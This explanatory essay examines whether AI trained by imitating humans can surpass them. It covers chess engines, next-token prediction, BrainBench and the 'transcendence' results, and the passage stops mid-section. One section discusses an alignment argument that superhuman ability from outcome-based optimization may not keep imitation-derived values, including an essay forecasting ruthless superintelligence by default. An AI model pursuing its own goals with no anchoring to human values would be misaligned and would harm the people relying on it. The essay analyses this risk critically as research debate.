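# Whether AI can surpass humans by imitating them, and what happens to its values if it cannot

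## What is the argument that imitation has a ceiling?

Imitation learning trains an AI system to copy what people do. Engineers collect demonstrations, which are records of what people did or wrote in particular situations, and adjust the system until it gives the same outputs in those situations. Many robots learn to handle objects this way. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, also start with imitation, learning to predict the next piece of text that a person wrote. A model that has had only this first stage of training is called a base model.

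In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from its own attempts instead of from human examples. It tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. The reward is called outcome feedback when it depends on the result, such as whether a game was won or a proof passed its check, rather than on how closely the system resembles a person.

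Many researchers hold that imitation takes a system up to about human ability and that anything beyond that has to come from outcome feedback. Language models seem to get much of their apparent decency from copying people, and some of these researchers worry that it might do little to constrain superhuman abilities if those are learned another way.

### One chess position, learned two ways

Suppose a chess position has come up in a hundred recorded games, with the (invented) results below. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

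| Move | Players who chose it | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 60 | 0.48 |
| Push a pawn | 30 | 0.50 |
| Sacrifice a knight | 10 | 0.70 |

Both methods produce a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. An imitator's policy, written π, is the one that minimizes

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$$

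Here D is the set of demonstrations, s is a situation and a is the action that the demonstrator took. The objective is the average, over all the records, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the recorded action. This is the cross-entropy between the system and the demonstrators, and it is low when the system gave high probability to what people did. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) train robots on the same objective, but write it without the minus sign and maximize it.

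In the chess position, cross-entropy is lowest, at about 0.90, when the policy exactly matches the players' own frequencies of 60, 30 and 10 percent. A policy that sacrificed the knight 90 percent of the time and split the rest evenly would score about 2.7, which is far worse. On these figures it would win more games, but the cross-entropy calculation doesn't use the right-hand column of the table.

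An RL system uses that column and ignores the middle one. It maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\,[R(\tau)]$$

where τ is a whole course of events, here a game, that comes about when the system itself acts on π, and R is the reward for it. The imitator would average about 0.51 in this position. Always sacrificing would average 0.70, if the figure holds up. It rests on ten games, so an RL system would play the sacrifice many more times and find out. It would also try moves that none of the hundred players chose, which the imitation objective gives a system no reason to do.

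The average in L is taken over what people did, while the average in J is taken over what the system does, so people enter J only through the choice of R.

In games, RL is usually accompanied by search and self-play. Search means examining many possible actions and keeping the best by some score. Self-play is RL in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes how the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines them. A neural network starts out random. A search program uses the network to look ahead and find better moves than the network would alone. Copies of this pair play each other, and the network then learns to predict the moves that the search chose and the results of the games. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the process repeats.

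Much of the learning in self-play is itself imitation, because the network learns to copy its own search. Whether imitation has a ceiling therefore depends on whether the demonstrator keeps improving, and a fixed archive of human games does not improve.

Monroe and colleagues also tested something close to the two-way chess example, using one network design. They trained one version on online games between people, and it predicted the player's move 57.1 percent of the time. They trained another on stored games from Leela's self-play, so it copied a strong engine and did no RL of its own. Using this second version in the full engine raised the engine's Elo chess rating by over 100 points, and the improved engine beat Stockfish, the usual champion, in several computer tournaments.

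### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. A system that only imitates people reaches roughly human ability.
2. Going well beyond human ability takes optimization against outcomes.
3. Imitation shapes a system's values, by making the system resemble people.
4. Optimization against outcomes does not aim at that resemblance.
5. So imitated values may not govern the strongest abilities.

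"Values" here means what a system tends to pursue, protect and refuse across situations, with no claim that it feels anything.

The February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) makes the whole argument. It claims that when an AI does something impressive, in practice it has either searched for actions that bring about a result it is after or learned to do what a skilled person would do. If language models keep drawing their abilities from imitation, the essay argues, they will never get far past human data, and some other design will reach superintelligence instead. If somebody does get them far past human data, it will be by making them optimize for consequences. Either way, superintelligence comes from optimizing for consequences. The essay concludes that we should expect ruthlessness by default, unless somebody invents new techniques.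 This is much stronger than step 5, which says only "may not govern". Without further argument, the premises above support only that weaker claim.

The argument's premise, that an imitator is limited by its expert, has a weaker and a stronger version. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, say only that imitators are not, in general, designed to outperform their experts, and they list methods that add to imitation so that they can. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a robotics survey, makes the stronger claim that a policy cannot exceed the level of its demonstrations. It says that improving on them requires a measure of performance, which reinforcement learning supplies as its reward. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the same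 bound a "ceiling".

The formula for L doesn't reward outperforming anyone, so a model trained on it is "not meant to" surpass the people it imitates. It doesn't follow that the model "cannot" surpass them, and as a universal claim that is false. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess transcripts alone and found that it sometimes outplayed every player in its data. The claim may still hold in the usual case, and how common the exceptions are is an empirical question.

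### The half about capability

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 position paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes the best-known recent case for the first two steps. Silver played a central part in the Go program AlphaGo and its successors, and Sutton is a pioneer of RL. They grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but say that imitation "in isolation" has not produced superhuman intelligence across many important topics, and likely cannot.

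They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. They also argue that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people now understand, so no existing record contains them. Finally, they worry that a system that learns to reason from people will inherit their errors. One trained on human answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and people got past such thinking by experimenting and observing the results.

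Silver and Sutton argue that a reward doesn't lift the ceiling by itself. Developers often train language models on rewards from human raters, who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and argue that a system trained on it cannot discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which are based on consequences, such as whether the person who ate a cake found it tasty, rather than on an expert's opinion of the recipe. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

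Training on human ratings probably has a higher ceiling than training on human demonstrations, because people can often recognize good performance that they can't produce. Song and colleagues give an example. Human operators steering robots remotely succeeded in at most one attempt out of ten at carrying a plate of loose tomatoes, standing a marker on end or pouring wine, but they could see at once what had gone wrong. A coding agent wrote "guardrails", software that filters the operator's commands, and revised them after each round. Success in collecting demonstrations rose to 70–90 percent, and policies that imitated the resulting data, with the guardrails still on, succeeded 60–70 percent of the time. The policies therefore did far better than the unaided operators, but not through imitation alone, since the agent revised the guardrails by studying which attempts had failed, which is a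 form of outcome feedback. People can also do these tasks with their own hands.

Silver and Sutton report no experiment of their own, and they call the slowdown in progress from human data demonstrable without giving a measurement. Both have since founded companies based on the thesis. Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which was valued at $5 billion by September 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* contrasts his view with that of researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI who think language models can still improve a great deal. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, which wants to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he puts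 language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. These ventures don't count against the argument, but they give both men a commercial interest in promoting it.

### The half about values

Silver and Sutton discuss safety in their paper, but they don't make the inference about values. They concede that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own over long periods, and that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret. They weigh these risks against some benefits. For example, an agent could notice that it is causing distress and adapt, and developers could gradually correct a bad reward. They don't say that imitation had been supplying something worth keeping.

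That claim comes from the alignment literature, the research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* is a direct reply, also from April 2025 and by the same writer as the superintelligence essay. It accepts the forecast that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience but rejects the reassurance. It argues that today's language models inherit their tendencies from people, so when a model acts kindly, that is some evidence that it is kind in the ordinary sense. An agent that learned everything from reward would not have inherited those tendencies.

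*Foom & Doom 2* (2025), a longer essay by the same writer, explains the mechanism. Training a language model on a human sentence directly disposes it to write the same thing in the same context. The model also picks up the desires and habits that produced the sentence, because they are part of what it has to reproduce. An RL agent that watches a person gets only information about that person, which it can use for whatever its reward favors.

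Chess provides a modest check on the step about resemblance. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that versions of the chess engine Leela picked the move a person had played at most 46 percent of the time. A version rated 2700 on the engines' own scale matched the moves of weak, middling and fairly good players equally often, 40 percent of the time, so it wasn't playing like any of these groups in particular. A typical position has twenty or more legal moves, so choosing at random would match about 5 percent of the time at most. Training Leela to win produced a lot of overlap with human play as a side effect, presumably because people are trying to win too.

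The claim that RL does not aim at resemblance to humans is weaker than the claim that it removes resemblance, and the argument requires something closer to the stronger claim. Leela began from random numbers, but developers usually apply RL to a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. The influence of that earlier training on the model's behavior, called anchoring, may or may not survive a good deal of optimization.

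### Three things "ceiling" can mean

People who argue about the ceiling often have different ones in mind.

Surpassing humans can mean making better individual decisions, such as choosing a better chess move, diagnosis or line of proof than the best demonstrator would have. The robotics surveys and the chess example both concern this sense.

Surpassing humans can also mean working more broadly or faster. No person knows medicine, tax law and organic chemistry at a specialist's level, so a system that only equaled the specialists in each would surpass everyone, even if none of its answers were better than theirs. Imitation seems well suited to this. The human-move predictor that Monroe and colleagues built imitates players across the whole range of skill, which no single player does. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that when the expert is a slow algorithm, its imitator can run faster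 and handle far larger problems, even if its individual decisions are no better.

Surpassing humans can also mean discovering things that no person knows, which is what Silver and Sutton care about most. The easier discoveries may follow from recorded facts that nobody has put together, while the harder ones need new observations of the world, which reading can't provide.

A system may pass one of these ceilings and not another. A chess engine makes better decisions than any grandmaster but can only play chess. A base model could answer every question less well than the best specialist and still cover more fields than any university. Discovery often consists of many ordinary steps, so a system that took such steps very fast, in many copies, might reach new results without making any single decision beyond a competent person's ability. If the abilities with the largest consequences need only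 breadth and speed, a system could acquire them by imitation, along with the values that imitation brings, and step 2 would be false for the abilities that matter most. If they need decisions or discoveries that only outcome feedback can supply, the concern about values remains, and the question becomes how much of the anchoring from imitation is left after the optimization.

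## Does learning to predict human text stop at human level?

People wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that a model that learned this text perfectly would not necessarily be limited to its writers' level of ability. "GPTs" are OpenAI's series of language models, but he uses the term for language models generally. He reasons that text records facts about the world as well as its writers' thinking, and that predicting a fact can take more ability than writing it down.

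### Text that is harder to predict than to write

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives a number and then its two prime factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list probably picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a few seconds. But a language model processes text from left to right, and 8633 comes first, so the model has to factor it to predict 89 with confidence.

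A model that can't factor can still learn that two-digit primes tend to appear in that spot. If it spreads its probability evenly over all 21 of them, its cross-entropy for that number is about 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 21). A model that can factor gets close to zero. Training therefore favors factoring, and continues to do so with larger primes, long after the model factors better than the person who typed the list. A laptop can instantly multiply two primes that are hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to manage it either. He claims only that the training objective doesn't stop rewarding improvement at human level.

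The task is hard because of the order of the text. If the list gave the primes first, the model would only have to multiply them. Order also matters in Yudkowsky's other technical example, in which some web pages print a hash before the text it was computed from. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse.

Scientific papers are a less exotic case. Suppose a paper describes giving a new drug to forty rats with high blood pressure, then reports that their average pressure fell by 18 percent after six weeks. The researchers had to run the experiment and measure the result, but they didn't have to predict it. A model that has read only the methods needs a good understanding of rats, blood vessels and similar drugs to put much probability on the right number. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay from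 the summer of 2026, gives a medical version, which it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors can record that a patient with an unknown disease had a cough and then a fever without understanding the disease, but a model needs something like a theory of the disease to predict the fever reliably.

Earlier papers don't completely determine what happens to the rats, though, whereas the factors of 8633 follow from the number itself. A commenter under *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a post on a related argument, gives the example of a paper describing a newly found species of bacteria, whose properties nobody could work out from first principles. However capable a model became, it would still make some prediction errors because the text it has read lacks the necessary information. That limit comes from the data and has no particular connection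 to human ability.

### What the objective leaves open

Yudkowsky also concludes that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

In a reply beneath the essay, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit grants that predicting internet text isn't capped at human level but rejects both conclusions. Human brains also work partly by predicting what their senses will report next, he says, and that task has no upper limit either. He gives the example of a friend who analyzed collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, whose brain therefore had to predict the output of a particle detector. In Kulveit's view, people and GPTs differ in the data they predict, their architecture and their resource limits. Those differences might lead a model to think as a person would or to predict people in a thoroughly inhuman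 way, and we can't tell which from the difficulty of the task.

He also points out that we can infer little from a system's objective about what it will learn. Imagining a mind that could predict lottery numbers, for example, teaches us little about the people who try to. A model has limited computing power, and training tends to direct it to where it reduces error most. Yudkowsky says GPTs learn to predict human mistakes rather than to make them, but Kulveit argues that the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to run the same faulty process that the person ran. Random mistakes are almost impossible to predict by any method.

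I think Kulveit has the stronger argument in this exchange. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* similarly criticizes the title, arguing that the essay shows that the training task is prediction but doesn't establish what kind of thing the trained model is.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asks in his own reply whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to" predict what a person would say, or "via" predicting it. He suggests comparing two ways for a model to forecast how a news story will turn out. In the first, it predicts the outcome directly. In the second, it predicts the words of a person reasoning step by step about the outcome, and that person's conclusion is the forecast. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human reasoning. In 2023, Christiano thought each method was better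 in some ways. He agreed that a model near the theoretical limit would have little use for the human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before models got that close.

His question matters for a model's values as well as its ability. A model that copied its reasoning from people may have picked up human habits too, but there is less reason to expect this if the reasoning emerged only because it improved prediction.

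Some evidence suggests that training on prediction can produce quite alien mechanisms. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how researchers at Anthropic examined the internals of the model Claude to see how it predicts line breaks in text. They found that it tracks its position in the line with helix-shaped structures in a six-dimensional space. The essay adds that human brains probably use equally strange mechanisms at that level, so the helices don't show whether the model's higher-level reasoning resembles ours.

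### A strong predictor can give weak answers

Language models are trained to minimize the same L as an imitator of chess players, so "predictor" and "imitator" describe two uses of one trained model. A predictor assigns probabilities to what a person will do next, while an imitator draws an action from those probabilities and carries it out. Predicting a person can require far more ability than imitating them displays. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can predict their errors. When she plays that person, she makes the same errors, although she is less error-prone herself.

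The chess position from the previous section shows how large the gap can be. A model that predicts moves only from how often the hundred players chose each one has a cross-entropy of 0.90. A much better model that could predict each player's move exactly from the earlier moves would have a cross-entropy of zero, a perfect score. But if it took over from each of the hundred players in turn, it would still castle 60 times, push the pawn 30 times and sacrifice the knight 10 times. Its average score in this position would still be about 0.51, no better than the players' own.

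titotal, a pseudonymous commenter under Yudkowsky's essay, objects along these lines. A future GPT trained on every human chess game, with computer games removed, would spend its effort on modeling a world champion like Magnus Carlsen. That would take a brilliant understanding of chess, but the engine Stockfish, which aims to win, would still crush it.

Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, answers that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the training games list the winner at the top, a user can write "white wins" at the top of a new game and let the model continue. He thinks a good enough predictor could then play at a superhuman level.

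Probability theory says how much a perfect predictor's play should change in a given position:

$$p(a \mid s, \text{win}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(\text{win} \mid s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,P(\text{win} \mid s,b)}$$

Here π is the players' own policy, P(win | s, a) is how often they won after choosing action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available moves b. If the average scores in the chess example are treated as chances of winning, the "white wins" header raises the probability of the sacrifice from 10 percent to about 14 percent. The average score rises from 0.508 to 0.516, compared with 0.70 for always sacrificing.

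Small gains like this can add up over a long game, and the header would help much more in a position where every move but one loses. But the header only reweights moves that people already make, so a brilliant move that nobody would play keeps a probability near zero unless all the alternatives are nearly hopeless. Averaging out the errors of many players can also improve on them, without a header.

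### People and models at the same prediction task

The distinction helps explain an odd result from 2022, when language models still wrote much worse than people. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in random web pages, showing them the right answer after each guess. The players were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at that point, scored 56 percent, and a model more than a thousand times smaller beat every one of them. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

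Some of that gap arose because people don't naturally think in tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In a second experiment, 54 people rated how likely each of two candidate tokens was, one real and one generated by the small model GPT-2, instead of making a single guess. People again did worse than small models, but the researchers think this was partly because people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities.

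Shlegeris and colleagues explain the mismatch with writing ability much as Yudkowsky would. A person can write coherently by finding one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including rare names and obscure facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models' advantage may reflect how much general knowledge they store, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning. So the models are superhuman at prediction in a sense, but much of their advantage may come from knowing trivia.

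BrainBench is a more interesting test because it involves predicting scientific findings. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) used 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each one, neuroscientists wrote a second version that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. The task was to pick the real abstract, so guessing would score 50 percent.

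The 171 human experts answered about six items each and averaged 63.4 percent correct. On items where their self-rated expertise was in the top fifth, they averaged 66.2 percent. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4 percent, and each beat the human average. Base models did better than versions trained further for conversation.

The researchers calculated each model's perplexity on both versions of an abstract, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy per token, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. This measured the ability inside the model directly, without asking it which abstract was real. Luo and colleagues note that asking in ordinary language may give less reliable judgments. A base model that scores 81 percent on the perplexity test might still, if asked for a results section, write one with the errors of a typical neuroscientist.

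The models might have done well because they had memorized the test items. To check, the team compared how predictable each passage was to a model with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it, since memorized text is more predictable to a model than its compressibility would suggest. The Gettysburg Address showed signs of memorization, but the BrainBench items didn't. Models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. A small model that the team trained from scratch, without the test items in its data, still beat the experts.

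I'm less sure that the models were predicting results from methods. Their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers showed them only the altered sentences, so the rest of the abstract mattered. But scientists write the background of an abstract after they know how the study came out, and what they choose to mention can hint at the result. The experts could see those hints too, but a model might be better at picking them up. That would be a superhuman ability, though a less impressive one than forecasting experiments.

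The models also seem to reach their answers differently from people. The correlation between which items experts found hard and which a given model found hard was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained models on scientific text printed backward, and these also did well on BrainBench. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated that comparison after correcting errors in the earlier setup, and again found that forward and backward models scored about the same. This shows that the task doesn't require reading as humans do, though it doesn't vindicate Yudkowsky's claim that human-like thinking would be surprising.

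Another follow-up, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025), combined the judgments of models and experts. It used test items that GPT-4 had written, because the experts were too far behind the models on the other items for a combination to look promising. The models also clearly outperformed the experts on the GPT-4 items.

Other forecasting tests have given less lopsided results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared GPT-4 with 119 experts on one large psychology experiment. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, and the experts' combined forecasts at 0.87. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models and experts on predicting the outcomes of natural science experiments from papers published after March 2025, too late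 to be in the models' training data. The models got between 14 and 26 percent right, and the experts about 20 percent. This test is much harder than choosing between two abstracts, and newer models may do better on it. GPT-4 and the models in *SciPredict* also had training beyond text prediction, so these scores aren't clean evidence of what imitation alone can do.

Still, BrainBench and the guessing game show that a model trained on human text can predict better than people, but they don't provide a way to turn better prediction into better answers.

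### Asking for an author who doesn't exist

In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever proposed a way past that limit. If the model is good enough, he said, you can ask it what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Perhaps no such person exists, he said, but the model might be able to extrapolate how such a person would act.

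Patel asked where that insight would come from, and Sutskever answered, "the data of regular people." He argued that to predict people well, a model has to work out what produces their behavior, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas. Once it has done that, it should be able to combine characteristics in ways no real person does, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree."

A model could plausibly imitate an imagined author whose characteristics already occur separately in its training data. The data contain plenty of text by cardiologists and plenty by tax lawyers, so a model could probably do a fair impression of someone who is both, which would surpass people in breadth. It is much less clear that describing an imagined author can produce better individual decisions than any in the data, because the model would have to continue a trend beyond its last example. Training adjusts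 a model to existing texts, so if none are by the imagined author, it never tests how the model responds to the description, and the result depends on how the model happens to generalize.

Prompting a model for exceptional wisdom also gets harder as the model gets better at prediction. Suppose a document begins, "The following essay is by the wisest person who has ever lived." The people who write such documents are mostly novelists, satirists, advertisers and people trying out prompts on a chatbot, all of them ordinary people writing today. An excellent predictor would take this into account and continue with an ordinary person's idea of wisdom. A cruder model might be easier to fool, but it would also have less insight to offer.

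Yudkowsky had run into the same difficulty in a comment on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*. He suggested training a model only on scientific papers up to 2010, each headed by its title and date, then prompting it with titles and dates from 2020. Predicting those papers perfectly would take enormous intelligence. But another commenter replied that the model might produce fiction that someone could have written in 2010 instead of a real 2020 paper. All its training papers would date from 2010 or earlier, so it could easily assign a higher probability to a false date than to a genuine leap forward.

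A defender of the idea in the same thread points to Darwin, who saw an oddly shaped orchid and correctly inferred that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist. Existing data can imply things that nobody has noticed, and a model could lower its cross-entropy by working some of them out. This supports the claim that the ability could develop inside the model, but the prompt would still have to elicit it. Whether a model could arrive at ideas that nobody in its data had is a separate question.

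Researchers could test the proposal on a small scale by training a model on chess games labeled with the players' ratings, none above 1500, and then labeling a new game 2500. If the model played much better than it did with a 1500 label, it would have extrapolated in Sutskever's sense. If it played like a 1500 player, or made odd moves because the label was unfamiliar, it wouldn't have. I can only guess, but I think modest extrapolation would work and a thousand points would be far too much.

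Sutskever has become more doubtful about how well models generalize. He spoke to Patel again in November 2025. According to *Ilya Sutskever*, a set of notes on the interview, his central claim was that current models generalize "dramatically worse than people," even though they beat people on many benchmarks. His example was a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when someone points out the second. His 2023 proposal relies on models generalizing well, though he wasn't discussing that proposal here.

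## How can a system trained only on human behavior outperform people?

A model may be able to outperform the people it learned from without extrapolating to an imagined genius, the route Sutskever proposed. Different people make different mistakes, so a model trained on many people can leave out the mistakes that only a few of them make. It can also combine knowledge that no one person has all of. Once a model works about as well as a person, its owners can run it faster or run many copies of it.

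### Why an exact copy can't beat its best demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues use the word *transcendence* for the case in which an imitator scores higher than every demonstrator in its training data. Suppose there are k demonstrators, with policies π₁ to π_k. For each situation s, one of them, picked at random, chooses an action a, and a reward r(s, a) scores the choice. Let J(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns over a fixed set of test situations, and let π̂ be the imitator's policy. Transcendence means that

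$$J(\hat\pi) > \max_i J(\pi_i)$$

To achieve transcendence, the imitator has to beat the best single demonstrator over the whole test. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes easier and harder standards. The easiest is to beat the typical person. The hardest, which he calls "super-strong", is to beat whoever does best on each question. A model that only equaled the specialists in every field would achieve transcendence without being super-strong.

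With unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, an imitator that minimizes cross-entropy ends up with the average of its demonstrators' policies:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

To get a policy's score in a situation, we multiply the probability of each action by its reward and add up the results. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the scores too:

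$$J(\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}J(\pi_i)\;\le\;\max_i J(\pi_i)$$

An exact copy of a group of players plays as though it picked one of them at random before each move and then made that player's move. If three players score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the copy scores their average, 0.5. An average can't be larger than its largest member, so an exact copy never outperforms the best player in the group.

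The proof treats each decision separately. In a full game every move changes which positions come next, so the result holds only approximately there.

### Leaving out the mistakes

A model doesn't have to draw its actions in exactly the proportions it learned. Language models usually have a setting called temperature, written τ, which reshapes the probabilities before each draw:

$$\hat\pi_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \hat\pi(b\mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

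A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the actions that were already most probable, and near zero the model always picks the most probable one.

Suppose three chess players reach a position with one good move, worth 1, and several blunders, worth 0. Each player finds the good move half the time and otherwise makes a favorite blunder, which is different for each player. A model that imitates the average of their play gives the good move a probability of 1/2 and each of the three blunders 1/6. If the model samples from these probabilities, it scores 0.5 on average, just like the players. At near-zero temperature, it almost always plays the most probable move, which is the good one, and scores about 1.

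The table adds two cases in which the players find the good move only 40 percent of the time.

| Players | Exact copy | Temperature 0.5 | Near-zero temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 50 percent of the time, different blunders | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Right 40 percent of the time, different blunders | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Right 40 percent of the time, same blunder | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0 |

Suppose a model is trained on players who choose the good move 40 percent of the time. If their mistakes are split evenly among three blunders, the model gives the good move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2, so a low temperature removes the blunders. If the players all make the same blunder, the model gives it a probability of 0.6, and a low temperature makes the model blunder every time.

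Lowering the temperature makes a model favor the demonstrators' most common choice, which can be wrong. In the earlier position where most players castled, a model at near-zero temperature would always castle. It would never play the stronger knight sacrifice, so it would average 0.48, slightly worse than the exact copy's 0.51.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if always choosing the most probable action outperforms the best demonstrator, so does sampling at any temperature below some threshold. They also prove that a model can outperform its demonstrator even when it learns from only one. Suppose a skilled bookkeeper types a random number in one entry out of twenty. The right number is still the most probable one for every entry, so a low-temperature copy of the bookkeeper makes no mistakes. This works only because the bookkeeper's errors are random. If the bookkeeper misunderstands a tax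 rule, the copy will misapply it every time.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games between people on the website Lichess, played from January to October 2023. They trained separate models on players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model was a transformer, the usual design for language models, but a small one, with 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It read games as strings of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. The researchers didn't give the models the rules or show them a board. When a model played, it lost if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

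The researchers then had each model play 300 games against three levels of the Stockfish engine, after measuring those levels' ratings on Lichess. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000-capped model. That model had seen only players rated 1000 or below, yet it played about 450 to 500 points above that limit. The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass its cap.

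Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games that the 1000-capped model had played at near-zero temperature and compared its moves with ones it might have sampled at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That makes sense if weak players often play reasonably for a while and then lose through one blunder.

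The theory assumes that all the demonstrators respond to the same situations, but after about move 15 almost every chess position is new. A vote on such a position is possible only if the model treats similar positions alike. The researchers mapped the model's internal representations and found that related positions tended to cluster.

The researchers attribute the 1500-capped model's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. To check for a lack of diversity, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than a hundred times in a sample of a million games, and found that the variety fell as the rating cap rose.

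Another possible explanation is that a rating of about 1500 was close to the best the three models could achieve, because they all had the same small network and had to keep track of the board from the moves alone.

A newer imitator plays much better than the 1500-capped model. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a network about four times as large on roughly a billion games between players rated 1800 or higher. In 200 games against the older model, with each playing its most probable legal move, it won 163, drew 30 and lost 7. Badanin changed both the players and the network, so the match doesn't show which of them limited the older model.

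Badanin also trained 14 versions to imitate individual top players. Thirteen became better at predicting their player's moves, but all 14 stayed within about 40 rating points of the version they started from. That version took only about a third of the points against Stockfish limited to a setting of 2000. Top players would surely do far better, because they calculate many moves ahead, while these networks choose a move without any search. So although a network can surpass the weak players it imitates by avoiding their careless errors, one that imitates grandmasters may remain far weaker than they are.

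Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved several language models' scores on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. This suggests that the kind of error removal seen in chess also works in language, although the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

The researchers warn that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a commentary on the paper, likewise treats the models as a way to extract diverse human knowledge and make it more useful, and says that majority voting "only goes so far". This kind of gain poses little threat to anchoring, because the model improves by doing what people most often do.

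### Choosing the right expert

A vote gives every demonstrator equal weight on every subject. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls the gain from voting "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. With "skill selection", it answers legal questions as lawyers would and medical questions as doctors would. With "skill generalization", it combines what several people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

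Selection can work even at a temperature of 1. The proof that an exact copy can't outperform its best demonstrator assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to respond to every situation, but people tend to write about what they know.

Suppose half the questions on a test are legal and half are medical. A lawyer gets 90 percent of the legal questions right and 30 percent of the medical ones. A doctor does the reverse, so each averages 60 percent. If the lawyer wrote 80 percent of the legal text in the training data and the doctor wrote 80 percent of the medical text, a model that imitates this text exactly gets 78 percent in both subjects (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30). If they each wrote half of both, it gets 60 percent. If each wrote 80 percent of the text on the other's subject, it gets 42 percent.

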